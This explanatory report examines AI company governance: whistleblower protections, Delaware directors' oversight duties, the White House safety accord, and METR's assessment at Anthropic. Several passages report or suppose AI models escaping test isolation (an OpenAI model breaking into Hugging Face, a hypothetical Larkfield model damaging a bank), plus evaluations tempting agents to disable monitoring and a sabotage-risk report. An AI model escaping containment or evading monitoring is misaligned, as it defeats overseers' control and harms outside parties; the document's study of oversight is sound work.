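The researchers also want OpenAI to stop any development that would make its models harder to monitor. Developers now rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and colleagues say this monitoring is getting harder, and that nobody yet knows how to develop models safely without it.

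Their remaining request is that OpenAI keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The embedded assessments that began in November appear much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators with narrow access depend more on staff to tell them where to look, so outside checks would also be weaker if staff were afraid to speak up.

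### A petition that the bosses signed

In the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff at several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition about the risk that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond human control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing progress, which no company or country wants to do alone. It does not call for an immediate pause.

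By late July, 1,171 employees had signed. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The three dismissed researchers said 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed a petition in which more than 1,100 employees called for a brake on AI, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected the same day that talk of AI doom and centralised control was more dangerous. Other critics suspected that leading companies wanted regulation that would favour them.

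The petition is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common among the people who build it, but much weaker evidence that they can challenge their managers. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and nobody had to name a model that their own company should delay. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives objected to particular tests as a release date approached, which is harder. Staff can be very powerful when nearly all of them act together, as when OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023, but two people worried about monitoring don't have that power.

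### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A patchwork of these laws covers AI workers in the United States, and the most ambitious proposal was still before Congress in August 2026.

| Rule | Reports it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, reported by a frontier developer's safety staff | In force since January 2026 |
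| New York's labour law | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, in any industry | In force |
| US securities law | Fraud on investors | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific danger from AI, even where no law forbids it | Bill introduced in May 2025; not law by August 2026 |
| Amendment to the US defence bill | Nearly the same, with contractors covered too | Proposed in June 2026; not law by August |
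| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Extended to the AI Act in August 2026 |

Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill offered the best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year.

SB 53 would probably not have protected the two OpenAI employees much. It covers only staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the law to these staff and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Unless the developer has broken the act itself, the danger must also be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A tester who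 sees that a model isn't being monitored properly may not know whether the harm could be that severe.

The federal bill would protect anyone who reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Under a standard this loose, some employees would reveal valuable secrets because of a mistaken hunch, and others might present an ordinary grievance as a safety concern. But requiring a reasonable belief excludes the weakest claims, and a report to a government office exposes far less than one to a newspaper. Most of the danger from frontier models involves things that no law yet forbids, so protecting only reports of lawbreaking would leave out many important warnings. Koch, who co-wrote the article in favour of the bill, helps AI whistleblowers for a living and is not neutral, but the argument seems right on this point.

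The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels and normally to respond to reports within three months. Since November 2025, people have been able to report breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office. These rules may do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco whose employer retaliates there.

Even under a broad law, an employee still has to contest the employer's motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the October dismissals as another reason not to rely on the companies' own rules.

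SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which employees can report dangers anonymously. Developers must give the employee monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive it. The channel gives employees a useful way around a manager who hides bad news, though three months is a long time when a company is testing a new model.

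### Would better channels have changed the outcome?

Employees find problems that other people miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41%, against 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees whose names came out said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

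Internal hotlines seem to help as well. Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that American companies whose staff used them more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. This does not prove that the hotlines caused the difference, because well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits.

Aviation shows the value of warning other companies. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on that approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's. Two years later the United States set up a confidential reporting service, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.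 Pilots who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty. Flying became much safer over the following decades, though better aircraft and training make it hard to say how much the reports contributed. AI companies whose models have all escaped from tests could learn from one another in the same way.

A closer parallel to the OpenAI case comes from a hospital in Bristol, England. From 1990 an anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, warned senior colleagues that too many babies were dying after heart surgery there. The operations continued until 1995. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more infants had died in the last four of those years than would have died at a typical unit. Bolsin easily found people to tell, but they had the power to carry on and did not accept that they should stop.

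The two OpenAI employees' emails also reached top executives, so a better route to the same people would probably have brought the same reply. The board's safety committee might have been more receptive, since its members did not have to deliver the release. But Reuters reports that staff had also taken earlier security complaints to the board, which gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI's proposed automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would not have helped much on its own, because the executives had answered these emails.

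A rule requiring the executives to get their answer approved by someone outside the release team would have been more likely to work. The executives would have had to explain to a person with no deadline why the existing monitoring was good enough, and the tests could have been delayed until that person agreed.

How expensive such a rule would be depends on how many warnings are false alarms. Journalists found these two emails after something had gone wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings its executives received in those months about dangers that never appeared. If there were hundreds, stopping for each one would have been very expensive. OpenAI could learn how often warnings are false alarms by logging every serious warning, the reply and what happened next, and it could let the board's safety committee read the log.

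## What must directors do about AI risk, and how many boards do it?

A log of staff warnings helps a board only if the directors read it and act on it. Delaware law requires directors to make an honest effort to learn about the most serious risks, and not to ignore what they learn. If they decide honestly and take reasonable care to inform themselves, they owe no damages even if they approve a risky model that loses the company a great deal of money.

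### Why courts rarely punish bad decisions

Lawyers call this protection the business judgment rule. When shareholders sue over a decision that went badly, a Delaware judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Shareholders can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to profit personally. If they can't, the judge won't consider whether the decision was wise. Judges know less about business than directors do, and directors who had to pay for every loss would refuse many risks that shareholders want them to take.

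Suppose the directors of Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, read two conflicting expert reports on a new model, question both experts for an afternoon and vote to release it. A gang then uses the model to rob a bank's customers, and Larkfield loses its largest contracts. A lawsuit against the directors would very probably fail, even if most safety researchers would have voted against release.

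The rule covers decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing. If directors made no decision because they had not tried to find out what was going on, the duty of oversight applies instead.

### Ice cream, aircraft and harassment

The duty's modern form comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. He also called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. That was still true more than two decades later, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

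Shareholders can bring such a claim by alleging either that the board never made a real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that it had one and consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Claims that directors had no system for monitoring a risk seemed almost hopeless until Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but according to the complaint none of the results reached the board. The directors' only recorded discussion of sanitation in 2014 was a manager's report that an outside audit "went well".

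A lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had sanitation controls, and the judge thought the shareholder was complaining that they had worked badly. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that the board needed its own system for overseeing food safety, because a company that makes only ice cream can't survive if people are afraid to eat it. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject and did not require managers to report on it.

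Two years later, Zurn (2021) applied the same reasoning in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a case about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but in practice mostly financial risk. The board held its first call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and directors did not have to join. They did not hear from the heads of engineering and safety at Boeing's airliner division until after the second crash. Employees had complained to managers about the plane's safety but had no channel to take their concerns to the board.

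Boeing's directors argued that they had followed the aviation regulator's long review of the plane. Zurn answered that a company can satisfy its regulator without the board monitoring safety at all. The same reasoning could apply if an AI developer filed every report the law requires but its directors never read them.

Neither judge found any director liable. Both were deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage a court takes the shareholders' allegations as true. Boeing's directors then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

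In January 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run the company. McDonald's shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). The judge started from the fact that a board depends on officers for timely information (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, 2023). An executive at a Delaware company who received a warning like the two emails at OpenAI would therefore have to consider whether it was serious enough to report to the directors.

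Five weeks later, the same judge threw out the McDonald's shareholders' whole case, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit* (2023) reports. According to JD Supra, the facts the shareholders alleged did not suggest that the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors were therefore fit to decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, and the shareholders could not make that decision for them.

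### What shareholders must prove

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company lost the money. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so a shareholder who wants to sue on its behalf must first give specific reasons why the board can't be trusted with that decision, usually that most of the directors would probably be liable themselves or are too close to someone who would. In Blue Bell's case, the shareholder needed eight compromised directors, and the lower court counted seven. Strine added Blue Bell's retired finance chief, who owed his whole career to the family that ran the company. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him.

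The shareholder needs these facts at the start, before the court will order anyone to hand over emails or answer questions. But Delaware law lets shareholders request some company records before they sue. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore told directors to document their work on safety as well as do it. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited these requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers. If those records don't mention a risk, the omission can be evidence against the directors, as it was at Blue Bell and Boeing.

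To win, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which in these cases means they knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. A judge may infer bad faith if the directors made no effort at all, but even a weak effort usually protects them. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into American government agencies. The board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity, but neither told the full board anything about it for about two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith. He also noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law. Courts are much harsher on directors who do that than on directors who fail to foresee a business risk.

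Earlier suits over stolen data had ended similarly. Delaware Lawyer (2020), a legal magazine, noted that courts had dismissed most of them, including those involving Wyndham and Target, while Home Depot and Wendy's had settled.

### Two boards and an AI failure

None of these leading cases concerns an AI system, so they offer only partial guidance on how Delaware judges would treat a board's failure to supervise AI. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight And Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) predicted that courts would increasingly have to rule on AI risk.

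Fernbank, an invented hospital group, uses AI to read scans, and its directors have never discussed AI. After a software update, the AI misses tumours for a year, and Fernbank pays large settlements to patients. If the board had no committee or regular report on patient safety, a shareholder lawsuit against the directors would closely resemble the Blue Bell case and could well go ahead. But if a patient-safety committee met every quarter and never considered the scanning software, the shareholders would be complaining about a gap in a working oversight system, and would probably lose.

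A board doesn't breach its duty just by never discussing AI. It matters more whether the directors were monitoring the danger that AI made worse, and how central that danger was to the business. A furniture chain whose board had never discussed its customer-service chatbot would face little risk from a suit claiming such a breach.

Larkfield's directors, by contrast, receive a report from the chief risk officer every quarter. In three reports in a row, the officer warns that nobody is monitoring certain tests and that a model has twice tried to leave its test environment. According to the minutes, the board "noted" each report and moved on to sales. A model then escapes and damages a bank's computers, and Larkfield has to pay for the repairs. Because the reporting system worked, the shareholders would sue over the ignored red flags, and the minutes would show when the directors learned of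 them.

The directors' best defence would be that they had responded in some way, such as by asking for a plan or setting a deadline. Even a weak response makes bad faith harder to prove. They could also argue that they had discussed the warnings and decided to accept the risk, a decision the business judgment rule might protect. That defence would fail if they knew the company was breaking the law.

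Larkfield's board knew more than Fernbank's, and there is more written evidence against it, so the law may seem to favour boards that know less. Missing-system claims reduce that advantage, but only where the board made almost no effort to monitor something essential to the company.

### A duty to the company

Zurn acknowledged that the main victims of the Boeing crashes were the dead and their families. But a suit for breach of the duty of oversight compensates the company, so insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing, and the families had to bring their own claims under other laws.

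The duty therefore gives directors a reason to protect outsiders only so far as harming them would cost the company money. It is also weak against the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one costs them nothing extra. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but most companies' directors have no such duty.

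### What California and the European Union require

AI laws can partly close this gap by making a danger to outsiders a legal problem for the company, as California's SB 53 has done since 1 January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, explain how they make sure staff follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

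SB 53 contains little about directors beyond a requirement that they see employees' reports of danger every quarter. It may affect them more through shareholder lawsuits in Delaware's courts than through its fines, which the company pays and which, at up to $1 million per violation, are small for a frontier developer. A large developer that breaks its own published framework now also breaks California law. If directors knew about the violation and let it continue, shareholders could accuse them of knowingly allowing the company to act illegally, one of the few accusations against which the business judgment rule does not protect directors.

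In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at freezing state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026). The order can't repeal a state law by itself.

The EU's AI Act also places its duties on organisations. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to say who oversees these risks, who is responsible for managing them and who checks the work, and to give the oversight to the board or a similar independent body.

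The most important rules for deployers cover high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone most of them until December 2027. Makers of high-risk systems will then have to set out managers' responsibilities in writing, and deployers will have to assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

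The act's fines fall on the companies that make or use AI systems. A director might have to compensate the company for letting it break the act, depending on the country's company law. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by four advisers and academics who work with boards, therefore overstates the risk when it warns that directors face personal liability under the act if their oversight falls short.

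### What boards say they do

Surveys suggest that the boards of most large companies discuss AI, but that only about a quarter of boards have written it into a committee's duties.

| What was measured | Result | Source of the figure | What the source sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors who say their board doesn't know enough about AI | Two-thirds | EY, 2025 | Auditing and consulting |
| Directors who call themselves fluent in AI | 23% | Conference Board, 2026 | Membership and research for companies |
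| Directors who say AI is the board skill most in need of strengthening | 71% | PwC, 2026 | Auditing and consulting |
| Boards that discuss AI at every meeting | 26% | Protiviti and BoardProspects, 2026 | Consulting and board recruitment |
| Boards that have added AI to a committee's charter | 27% | National Association of Corporate Directors, 2025 | Membership and training for directors |
| Public-company directors whose board has a formal AI policy | 22% | Diligent, 2025 | Software for boards |
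| S&P 500 boards with a technology committee | 17% | ESGAUGE, 2026 | Data on company governance |
| Large public companies that list AI as a material risk | 83% in 2025, up from 12% in 2023 | Conference Board, 2026 | Membership and research for companies |

CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bloomberg Government and PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) compile these figures but don't give the number of directors polled. Most of the organisations that produced the figures also sell advice, training or software to boards, so they would gain if directors felt unprepared. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but those on technology committees and risk disclosures are more trustworthy because readers can check them against companies' public documents.

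Some of the results are also less alarming than they look. A board can supervise AI properly without discussing it at every meeting. When Strine listed what Blue Bell's directors had failed to do, he gave quarterly or twice-yearly sessions as examples of a regular schedule. In Diligent's poll, another 60% of directors said their board had discussed AI policy or planned to.

The jump in disclosures may reflect legal caution more than closer board oversight. Investors may sue a public company that leaves a serious risk out of its filings, while adding another paragraph of warnings takes almost no effort. But once a company has told investors that AI could seriously damage the business, it would find it harder to argue in court that its directors had no reason to monitor that risk.

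PwC describes how boards usually divide the work. The full board handles AI strategy, the audit committee handles risks and controls, the compensation committee handles the effect on staff, and the nominating committee handles the board's own skills. This is sensible for a company that sells insurance or shoes, but a frontier developer that did the same could repeat Boeing's mistake. An audit committee with many financial duties may assume that someone else is responsible for the danger of the product itself.

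A formal policy does not guarantee effective oversight either. Nora Denzel, lead independent director at the chipmaker AMD, told contributors to the CLS Blue Sky Blog that some boards practise "vibe governance", meaning they feel reassured by having a policy, a training course and new software without knowing whether any of it works.

### Does good AI governance pay?

Directors might supervise AI more closely if they thought it would help the company's results. Some evidence suggests that investors respond to how companies design AI, but it is weak and has little bearing on boards.

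In *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared companies' numbers of "human-centric" AI patents with their firm-specific risk, which is how much a company's share price moves for reasons that wider market patterns don't explain. They used 16,461 yearly observations of companies listed in mainland China, covering 2015 to 2023. They used a language model to search nearly 2.9 million patents for human-centric AI inventions, meaning ones that suit the people who use them, include ethical safeguards and take account of wider interests.

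Companies with more of these patents had slightly lower risk. The paper's text gives the main coefficient as −0.024, but the regression table has −0.0024, and the follow-up tests fit the smaller number. Using that number, going from no such patents to one is associated with a fall of about 0.0017 in the risk measure, or roughly 2% of its average of 0.085. The result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

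The study can't show that human-centric AI caused the difference. Liu and colleagues adjusted for size, debt, profits, industry and year, among other things, but not for lasting differences between individual companies. They also matched companies with similar measured characteristics, but matching can't remove the effect of something unmeasured, such as the quality of management. A well-managed company may both file thoughtful patents and have a steady share price. Patents also record what a company invented rather than how its board oversees AI, so a company with very good patents may have a board that never discusses AI.

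PwC reports that between 2022 and 2025, S&P 500 companies that spent more than 0.5% of revenue on AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%, while those that spent less fell 2% short. The comparison leaves out companies, such as Nvidia, that build the technology. But successful companies have more money to spend on AI, so the returns may explain the spending. PwC also compared companies only by how much they spent, not by how careful they were.

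### A compulsory safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states change their company law to require a safety committee on every AI startup's board, rather than leaving the board's structure to each company. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and hold managers to the rules.

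Fan and Nguyen are sceptical of the unusual structures that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI invented, and point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that its structure wasn't working. They prefer to copy the audit committee, which public companies already have. Few people think a company should be free to decide whether to have its accounts checked independently, and a mistake in a frontier model could hurt many more people than an accounting mistake.

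The Boeing case gives their idea some support. In April 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's board created an aircraft safety committee, which was the first board committee to formally ask what had caused the crashes. The directors might have asked anyway after two disasters, but a committee responsible for only one subject has less excuse for not raising it.

The most obvious objection is the expense. Fan and Nguyen admit that their rule would take money startups need for building models, but think the danger justifies the cost. The danger clearly doesn't justify it for a company with twelve employees and an app that summarises meetings. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only above a threshold like the one in SB 53, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford three more directors.

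Finding those directors would be harder because, as with risk officers, few people have the expertise, and many of those who do have worked for the developers, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for startup investors, could keep a public list of candidates. That would give investors in AI companies influence over who supervises those companies.

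The comparison with audit committees also has limits. An audit committee can rely on detailed accounting standards and on outside auditors who know how to apply them, but AI safety has nothing as settled. Independence and expertise don't guarantee success either. An accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting.

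Having the committee might also lead the rest of the board to stop thinking about safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog contributors would rather spread oversight of AI across existing committees, and PwC warns against leaving it to one. Both mainly advise companies that use AI, where it affects hiring, accounts and customers in different ways. A separate committee makes more sense at a frontier developer, where the danger of the model is one large subject that the rest of the board may not have time to learn.

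An American company could escape a state company law fairly easily, because it can choose which state's company law governs it. Tesla, for example, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. A federal law, or a condition for selling AI in a large state, would be harder to avoid.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that it gives the committee little power. The board could reject the committee's recommendations, and a founder who controlled most of the votes could replace the committee's members. The law could require the committee's consent before the company released a model above a certain level of danger, and stop anyone from removing a member for refusing. Investors would probably resist that much more than they would resist paying for three directors.

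## How can a board find out whether safety controls work?

A safety committee with the power to refuse a release still has to know when to use it. Independent directors usually have other jobs, and most of what they know about the company comes from its managers. Larkfield's directors, for example, might meet six times a year. Before each meeting they receive a few hundred pages that executives wrote or approved, and at the meeting they have an afternoon for questions.

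Suppose a director reads on one page that Larkfield monitors 98% of the activity of its AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The director can't tell from that number whether the other 2% is a forgotten office tool or the training of the company's newest model. The engineer who produced the figure probably knows, but it reached the board through a team leader, a department head and a vice-president, each of whom may have cut some detail to save the next reader's time.

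Managers sometimes withhold bad news from the board, but sometimes they don't know it themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face got around a mechanism for keeping models off the web during tests. A week earlier, an executive could have sincerely told the board that the isolation worked. A board therefore needs someone to test the controls, as well as a way to learn what its managers know.

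### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies promised to set up checks of this kind when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The accord is very short. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

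1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

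This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with an outside checker added. The committee matters most for closing the information gap, because its members would hear from the people who run the controls, colleagues who check them and an outsider. Directors could start by asking about any differences between the three accounts.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

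Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more specific criticism that the accord asks for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the gap is real. One signatory could give a demanding evaluator free access to its offices for three months, another could hire a friendly consultancy for a week, and both could say they had kept their promise.

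### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has published the most detail. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

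Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a debatable choice by that standard, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and help clients adopt it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but its staff who sell Claude to clients would not welcome a damning report.

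OpenAI's board already had a safety committee when the company signed. OpenAI's own embedded assessments, which were more restricted, began in November. In October METR reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

It is much less clear what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have changed since September, and the accord gives no regulator the power to require them to disclose this. METR lists Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI or Nvidia, among the companies with which it has previously tried out risk assessments.

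### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

The accord lets a company choose "an auditor or evaluator" for the outside check, but these are usually different jobs. An auditor compares a company's practices with a written standard, while an evaluator measures what a model can do or how it behaves under pressure.

Larkfield's policy might require two people to approve any change to the monitoring software. An auditor would check a sample of last year's changes for both signatures. An evaluator would give an agent a reason to switch off the monitoring, then see whether it tried and whether anyone noticed. Larkfield could pass the audit even if the software missed half of what the agents did, because the policy only requires signatures. It could also pass the evaluation and fail the audit, if the monitoring worked well this month but a single engineer could change it alone.

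Some audits need no special access. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed a deadline under its own Responsible Scaling Policy for Claude Mythos. The version in force at the time suggested that some internal uses of a new model would require the company to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days. The argument depends on how one reads the policy, but anyone can follow the reasoning by comparing the policy's text with the dates.

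Desai thinks that AI companies need the skills of both technical evaluators and professional auditors, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole system. Combined products have begun to appear. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a startup, now offer an established audit of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual certificate, though a frontier developer may change its models several times between tests.

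Internal auditors can do much of this work if they report to the board. They know the company's systems, can visit without notice and remain after an outside team leaves. They could trace twenty alarms from when they sounded to when someone dealt with them, or stage a harmless escape and time the response. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and few could judge a disputed result about a frontier model without help.

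### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 is the best public example of how much an outside team can learn. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company uses its models to help build their successors, it may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its safety staff or board had planned for.

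The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

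Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

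These numbers are uncertain and may not apply to work that is harder to grade, but they would still have been valuable to a director. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A board that heard only that result might have thought that progress had sped up enormously. If METR's central estimate is right, a board that meets every three months now faces about as much progress on this kind of task between meetings as it used to face in six months.

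METR also checked a public claim in Anthropic's August risk report that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. A confidential version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

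The public sentence was defensible, but it left out that the company was close to the threshold and unsure whether it had crossed it. An executive who shortens a technical report for the board can easily leave out the same kind of information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

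An earlier review caught more basic mistakes. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A director who read only the report would have reached the right answer for poor reasons, and might have trusted a similar survey later, when the answer could be wrong.

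None of this work tested whether Anthropic's safety controls would stop a misbehaving model. METR had done some of that testing in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. That exercise was probably more useful than the estimate of research speed to a director who wants to know whether the controls work, though it attracted less attention.

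### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It did not control the conclusions, and METR could tell readers when a finding depended on redacted information. But according to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

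Earlier redactions had been much lighter. A report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work had only five. In its review of that report, METR (2026) asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing parts affected any disagreement. METR thought that publishing the missing passages would have done Anthropic some harm and that the public would have learned little from them.

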